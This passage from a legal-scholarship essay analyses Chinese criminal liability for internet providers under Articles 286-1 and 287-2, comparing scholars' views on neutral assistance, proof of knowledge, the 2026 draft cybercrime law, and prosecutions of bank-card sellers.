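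In her clearest example, a man named Hu rented out software that let more than 2,000 users in China reach foreign websites through unauthorised connections. The police summoned him twice in 2016 and told him to stop. On 20 October they imposed an administrative penalty and ordered him to end the service, but he kept doing exactly what the order prohibited until 30 December. A Shanghai court convicted him under Article 286-1. Although Hu resembled an access provider, the safe harbour would not have helped him, because the authorities objected to the connection itself and not to anything his users sent through it.

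A Kunming court's conviction of a manager at Yuante, a telecoms company, is harder to justify. In 2016 the regulator penalised Yuante for breaking the rules on registering customers under their real names, and ordered it to correct the violations. The industry ministry criticised its registration practices twice more in 2017. In 2018 the manager supplied between 30,000 and 40,000 recycled SIM cards to another company, which chose some of them, registered them in violation of the rules and sold them. Buyers used them to steal WeChat accounts still linked to the old numbers.

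Cheng accepts that this counted as a refusal because the resale continued the same type of risk that the regulator had identified. She would not extend an order to a duty it did not mention. But "the same type of risk" can be read broadly. Applied to Yunhe, it could turn an order about 300 listed videos into a duty to find similar ones, which the safe harbour would exclude. Wang's approach gives companies a clearer limit, while Cheng's makes it harder for them to comply with the wording of an order and carry on the same business in another form.

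Cheng classifies duties rather than providers because companies with the same technical function may have very different control over a risk. Under her scheme, if a platform's own design drives the crime, she wants the court to consider the more serious offence before Article 286-1. She cites Chenlong, a games platform where players could exchange virtual coins for money through dealers. Regulators had ordered it to ban the dealers' advertisements and stop disguised transfers of coins between accounts. The defence argued that Chenlong had failed only in its management. A court in Nanchang found that the conduct also met the definition of the Article 286-1 offence, but convicted the operators of running a casino, which carries a heavier penalty.

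Such cases may help explain why prosecutors rarely use Article 286-1. Serious involvement leads to a heavier charge, and a company that obeys the order commits no offence. Cheng reports that some scholars also blame the requirement of an order, because a company that neglects its duties for years escapes liability if no regulator issues one. Removing the requirement would close that gap, but providers would then have to work out their duties from broadly worded laws at the risk of prison.

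### The draft law of 2026

Legislators are adding to the duties that an order can enforce. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, strengthened legal liability, as Xinhua (2025) reported in *网络安全法完成修改* ("Revision of the Cybersecurity Law Completed"). On 31 January the Ministry of Public Security published a draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law, which has been on the legislative agenda since 2021 according to CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment* (2026). The draft has no legal force until the national legislature passes it. Public comment closed on 2 March, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) had recorded no further step by mid-2026, when the ministry was still processing the responses.

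The draft law would require providers to prevent cybercrime in ways that suit their type of service, size and abilities. This partly meets Wang's demand for differentiation, but the draft uses the distinctions to assign duties and not exemptions:

- Access providers would have to find and block websites, addresses and applications that break state rules.
- Hosting and cloud companies would have to monitor for, block and deal with illegal information, malicious code and unlawful virtual private networks.
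- Publishing, search, payment, gaming, generative AI and other services would each have similar duties for their own risks.
- Network operators would have to report signs of crime to the police and provide technical support for investigations, including decryption.

If a provider failed to take the required measures, the authorities could order it to correct the failure, warn it, or fine it 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. In serious cases the fine would rise to as much as 5 million yuan, and the authorities could suspend the business or revoke its licence. Managers and other staff directly responsible could each be fined up to 200,000 yuan. The draft leaves criminal liability to existing law. It contains no exemption for a provider that did not know about illegal material or removed it promptly.

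The draft would change the first situation most for Yunhe. A storage company that knew nothing about the 300 videos could be in breach because it had no system for finding them. The authorities could then order it to install one, and if it refused and enough illegal videos spread as a result, a prosecutor could use Article 286-1. The defence could no longer argue that the duty to monitor rests on vague wording, because a national law would impose it on cloud services by name. The draft also allows mandatory national standards to set the details, so a court would have to decide whether breaching a technical standard breaches a duty laid down in "laws and administrative regulations", as the offence requires.

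## Aiding users' crimes and the defence of neutral assistance

A provider that has received no official order cannot commit the Article 286-1 offence, but it may still be an accomplice to a user's crime or commit the separate aiding offence in Article 287-2. When Wang wrote in 2016, scholars' leading defence to such charges was the theory of neutral assistance. Under this theory, a hosting company should not be criminally liable merely because it gives a fraudster the same service as its other customers.

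Wang names Chen Hongbing and Zhou Guangquan among the supporters of the neutral assistance theory. Chen argued in 2009 that supplying internet access, a platform or peer-to-peer software is a neutral business activity and does not make the supplier an aider. In 2015 Zhou reached the same conclusion about companies that supply the technical services listed in Article 287-2, such as server hosting. Che Hao, another criminal lawyer, added a practical reason that year. He warned that making companies police the internet assigns the job to the wrong part of society and could eventually suffocate the industry.

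Wang replies that the theory cannot cover providers in general. He accepts that it has some force for access providers, which only carry data and have very little duty to monitor it. But caching and storage providers have strong technical control over the space they manage. Once they know it contains illegal material, they have a duty to remove or block that material, and if they do nothing they may commit a crime that neutrality does not excuse.

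Wang disagrees with Chen and Zhou less than it seems, because they were mainly defending the supply of a service, whereas Wang's reply concerns the later failure to remove content. A storage company that was innocent when it opened an account can become guilty if it leaves the account open after learning what is in it.

### Why Wang rejects a general defence

In his 2020 article in *The Jurist* (法学家), Wang goes further and argues that neutral assistance is not a defence for anyone. Existing theories distinguish neutral from criminal assistance either by the helper's state of mind or by objective features of the help, and he finds neither approach convincing.

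Wang then argues that calling assistance "neutral" or "everyday" does not in itself determine whether it is criminal. Selling a kitchen knife is an everyday act, but this does not settle the case of a shopkeeper whose customer has just threatened to stab a neighbour. He thinks the real common feature of these cases is that the helper acts in the course of an occupation. However, sorting the cases by occupation is of limited use, and acting professionally is not a reliable reason to acquit, since an accountant who hides stolen money is also doing professional work.

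Wang concludes that the term "neutral assistance" describes help given to a criminal in the course of someone's job, without settling whether that help was lawful. He also finds the category too broad and mixed for a single justification, so he asks courts to consider four factors together: the creation of risk, the connection in time and space, industry norms, and whether the helper could legally be expected to act differently.

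### The four factors applied to a payment company

The explanations below use these terms in their ordinary criminal-law sense, and the example is invented. Lantong Pay processes card payments for 40,000 online shops. One shop takes money for phones it never delivers.

A helper creates a relevant risk by making crime more likely than society accepts from a normal service. Every payment system makes fraud slightly easier, for example, but society accepts that risk. The connection in time and space means how close the help is to the crime. Industry norms are the rules and usual practices of the trade. The last factor reflects the idea that criminal law should not blame people for failing to do what nobody could reasonably demand of them.

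| Factor | Facts that favour Lantong | Facts that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Creation of risk | It gave the shop a standard account | It split the shop's income among twenty accounts to avoid setting off fraud alarms |
| Connection in time and space | It opened the account two years before the fraud began | It paid out the victims' money on the afternoon they paid |
| Industry norms | It checked the owner's identity and business licence | It skipped the delay that payment companies usually impose after repeated complaints |
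| Expectation of other conduct | It could not tell this shop's payments from those of honest shops | An employee had read the complaints and could have stopped the payout |

The verdict is easy if all four factors favour the same side. But suppose that Lantong gave the shop a standard account and followed every norm of its trade, none of which required a delay, and that an employee read thirty complaints about missing phones and still let the money go out that afternoon. The first and third factors favour Lantong, and the other two count against it. Knowledge is not one of the four factors, but aiding requires intent, so the complaints would also be relevant to that requirement. Wang gives no factor priority, so two careful judges could reach opposite verdicts.

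This is a serious weakness for a company that has to decide what to do before the payout. Of the four factors, it can check only industry norms with much confidence in advance. You Haomin's *On the Punishability of Network Neutral Helping Behavior* (2024) relies on a similar idea, treating compliance with regulatory law as the only objective ground for exempting a helper. For liability, he also normally requires that the helper was generally aware of the harm and actively intended to promote the crime. Lantong would not be liable if it had obeyed the regulations, which gives it a clear rule to follow. But a company could also knowingly pay money to thieves without being liable whenever the regulators had not foreseen the method. Wang's approach handles that case better, but it gives honest companies less warning.

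### Two attempts at a single test

Other scholars still think that one test can decide when neutral help is criminal. Yao Wanqin (2017), in *Neutral Help Behavior and Objective Imputation Theory*, reports that few scholars still want to punish all such help, because doing so conflicts with a free market. He relies on objective imputation, a German theory about when a result counts as a person's doing. On his reading, an aider is liable only if the aider created a prohibited risk and that same risk led to the harm.

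Suppose Lantong sets up the twenty accounts but the shop collects its victims' money through a different company. Yao would not punish Lantong as an aider, because the prohibited risk it created was not realised. Wang's list of factors includes the creation of risk but not its realisation, so a court using it might not reach the same result. To do so, it would have to rely on the weak connection between the accounts and the fraud.

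Lin Dao (2025), in *論幫助犯的歸責基礎* ("The Basis for Imputing Liability to Aiders"), traces the problem to the general theory of aiding. Writing about Taiwanese and German law, he argues that the usual tests, based on whether the help promoted the crime or increased its risk, give arbitrary results for all aiders, and that neutral assistance only makes this defect easier to see. German courts treat neutral assistance consistently, but without a clear objective requirement they have to rely on the helper's state of mind alone.

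Lin would punish help only if it is enough to change the principal's criminal plan and so raises the overall risk. Supplying something the plan already included remains a permitted risk. Lantong commits no crime by providing the dishonest shop with an ordinary payment account if the shop always meant to use one. But Lantong may be liable if its salesman suggests splitting the money among twenty accounts, because that changes the plan.

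Lin and Wang agree that neutrality is not a separate excuse, but Lin's test is much easier to apply to Lantong. Lin's test would be hard to use under Article 287-2, though, because most plans for online fraud already include the services that the article lists. A Chinese court that adopted the test would rarely apply the article.

### Whether Article 287-2 creates an independent crime

In *On the Criminal Law Regulation of Neutral Help*, Qu Mu (2021) thinks the legislature made neutral assistance a separate offence through Article 287-2. She would prefer to treat most helpers as accomplices and convict them separately only where there are obstacles to accomplice liability or the help causes independent harm.

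Scholars disagree about whether the offence is independent. Yu Gaizhi and Chen Bowen (2025), in *帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪的适用困境及其克服* ("Difficulties in Applying the Offence of Aiding Information-Network Criminal Activity"), describe two main views. The first is that the article turns the aider into a principal. The second, which Zhang Mingkai defends, is that it only sets a separate penalty for people who remain aiders, so a conviction still requires that the user committed a wrong that fits the definition of an offence.

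Wang criticised this debate in a 2019 article in *Law Review*. According to Yu and Chen Bowen, he argues that the two views hardly differ and that scholars' criteria for separating them are unclear. He also finds a special penalty rule for aiders pointless, since the general rules already let courts reduce or waive the punishment of secondary participants, and do so more flexibly. Yet he reads the word "crime" in the provision strictly, so that the person who receives the help must have met all the conditions of a specific offence.

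On this reading, a platform whose ten thousand users each stay below the threshold has not aided a crime. Zhang Wenxin and Guo Zhilong (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in *Theoretical Reflections on the Offence of Assisting in Information Network-related Criminal Activities*, a study of 120 judgments. They think the users' conduct need only be of a type the Criminal Law covers, whatever the amount. Deng Jinting, who also studied judgments for *网络空间中犯罪帮助行为的类型化* ("Classifying Criminal Assistance in Cyberspace"), takes a middle position, requiring proof that the user acted unlawfully.

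Article 12 of the 2019 judicial interpretation adopts a compromise. If practical obstacles make it impossible to verify whether the users' conduct amounted to a crime, a court can still convict the helper where the sums involved reach five times the usual thresholds or the consequences are especially serious. This makes it easier to convict a large platform. But because the rule requires that verification be impossible, it does not clearly apply when the police have identified the users and found that each stayed below the threshold.

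### Proving that the provider knew

The interpretation also deals with knowledge. Xie Tiantian (2026), in *帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪"主观明知"认定规则检视* ("A Review of the Rules for Finding Knowledge in the Aiding Offence"), reproduces Article 11, under which a court may find that a helper knew of the crime in any of these situations, unless there is evidence to the contrary:

1. the helper continued after a regulator had given notice;
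2. the helper received a report and did not carry out its legal management duties;
3. the price or method of the transaction was clearly abnormal;
4. the helper supplied programs, tools or support made specifically for crime;
5. the helper often used hidden connections, encryption, data destruction or false identities to avoid supervision or investigation;
6. the helper gave others technical help to avoid supervision or investigation;
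7. other circumstances are enough to show knowledge.

The second situation matters most to a storage company. If Yunhe, the company in the earlier example, ignores a private complaint, a prosecutor can use the complaint as evidence of knowledge under Article 287-2. Yunhe would therefore be unwise to wait for an official order.

Xie argues that courts have misunderstood the list in Article 11, which its drafters described as a set of presumptions. A true presumption requires the judge to treat knowledge as proved once the listed fact is proved, and in her view the defendant must then prove the opposite to the full criminal standard. But Article 11 provides only that a court "may" find knowledge. Xie concludes that the list describes ordinary inferences, which a defendant can defeat by raising a reasonable doubt. This difference could decide a case against a payment company with an unusual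 pricing scheme.

Official practice had moved the other way. In 2019 prosecutors published as a model a copyright case in which they had established that the helpers knew the unauthorised game servers they supported were criminal. Later that year the Supreme People's Court published a case in which the defendant knew only that a payment interface "might" carry criminal money. That standard is dangerous for every payment company, because they all know that some criminal money may pass through their systems.

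### From technology companies to bank cards

Most defendants, however, are not technology companies. In October 2020 the government began a campaign against the trade in bank cards and SIM cards, which fraud gangs use to move money and call victims. Xie found 331 judgments under Article 287-2 for the five years to 2019, 3,402 for 2020, 23,522 for 2021 and 13,069 for 2024. Her figures come from a commercial database, and courts have published fewer judgments since mid-2023, so the recent totals are probably too low.

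In one of Xie's cases, a defendant in Luoyang opened a bank account, for no payment, for a relative by marriage who wanted to pass money through it. Seven fraud victims paid 221,695 yuan into the account. The court imposed three months' detention and a fine of 1,000 yuan. Xie complains that courts in such cases work backwards from the stolen money to infer that the defendant knew. Other courts inferred knowledge because the defendant had signed a bank's warning form or watched an anti-fraud video.

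She examined 146 judgments in which the parties seriously disputed knowledge, and found that 98 of them stretched Article 11. She placed the remaining 48 under two other kinds of overreach, so the sample illustrates how the rule expands but cannot show how often courts apply it correctly. She proposes administrative penalties for people who merely sell or lend their own cards, and criminal punishment only for organised dealers.

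The authorities have partly accepted this criticism. On 28 July 2025 the two highest judicial bodies and the Ministry of Public Security issued a joint guideline of 16 articles. Under Article 5, Xie reports, courts should be cautious in finding knowledge and consider all the circumstances. According to LexisNexis' *Three Authorities Issue Opinions to Combat Assistance in Cybercrimes* (2025), the guideline aims, among other things, to avoid convictions based only on objective facts, and it also unifies the thresholds for "serious circumstances" in card cases.

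The guideline is harsher on organisers. According to China Daily's *Guideline targets cybercrime enablers* (2025), it singles out people who exploit minors, students, the elderly or the disabled, and those who supply technical support across borders or use deepfakes and other AI tools to assist cybercrime. In court data released the same day, more than 80% of defendants in aiding cases were under 35 and a third were under 25.

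### Proposals for dividing the offence

Jing Lijia's *On the Normative Attribute of the Offence of Aiding Cyber-related Criminal Activities* (2025) also starts from the rise in cases. Jing studied 1,796 judgments from one city in central China between 2021 and 2023 and found three kinds of help: organised help, help that may have been organised, and help with no sign of organisation. He argues that neither courts nor scholars had paid enough attention to these differences.

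Jing proposes treating Article 287-2 as a "substantive preparatory offence", which punishes conduct for preparing the way for a later crime. He divides the offence into organised and unorganised forms to distinguish between accomplices in the main crime, people guilty only under Article 287-2, and people guilty of nothing. This division suits the card trade, where a student who sells one card differs greatly from a dealer who buys hundreds. It is less useful for a hosting company, which is highly organised for lawful reasons.

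Yu and Chen Bowen instead classify help by how closely it is linked to the user's crime:

- Internet access and server hosting have a strong link, because the crime could not proceed without them. The helper's role resembles that of a co-principal, and courts should read the offence broadly.
- Storage and payment services have a partial link, because criminals can often replace them. Courts should read the offence narrowly.
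- Data transmission and advertising have a weak link and are the easiest to replace. Here the offence often overlaps with others, such as fraud, and the court should apply the heavier penalty.

They also require the helper to know about this link, including how far the help affects the crime. This requirement would protect many people who lent a card without asking questions.

Wang gives access providers the most protection because they are furthest from the content. Yu and Chen Bowen do almost the reverse, putting them in the strictest group because nobody can commit an online crime without a connection. But being necessary to a crime doesn't make a provider responsible for it. Electricity is just as necessary to online fraud, and power companies have about as little control over how customers use it. Hosting providers are better candidates for strict treatment, though a fraudster who loses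 one server can usually rent another.

Recent police action has concentrated on people who work for fraud gangs. On 6 December 2026 the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau released five example cases, according to Legal Daily's *公安部网安局公布5起打击帮信罪典型案例* (2026). All five involve helping telecom-fraud gangs abroad. Xinhua's *公安部网安局公布帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪5起典型案例* (2026) reports a conviction in only one of them. The defendant, in Hunan, set up equipment that let a gang call victims remotely, and in June a court sentenced the defendant to one year and two months in prison and a fine of 2,000 yuan.

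In the case closest to Wang's subject, the police in Tianjin accuse a suspect of renting servers to provide technical services to a gang. If the accusation is true, the suspect was not offering an ordinary service to the public, so a neutrality defence would be weak under almost any theory. The company that owned the servers would be a harder case, but the bureau announced no charge against it.
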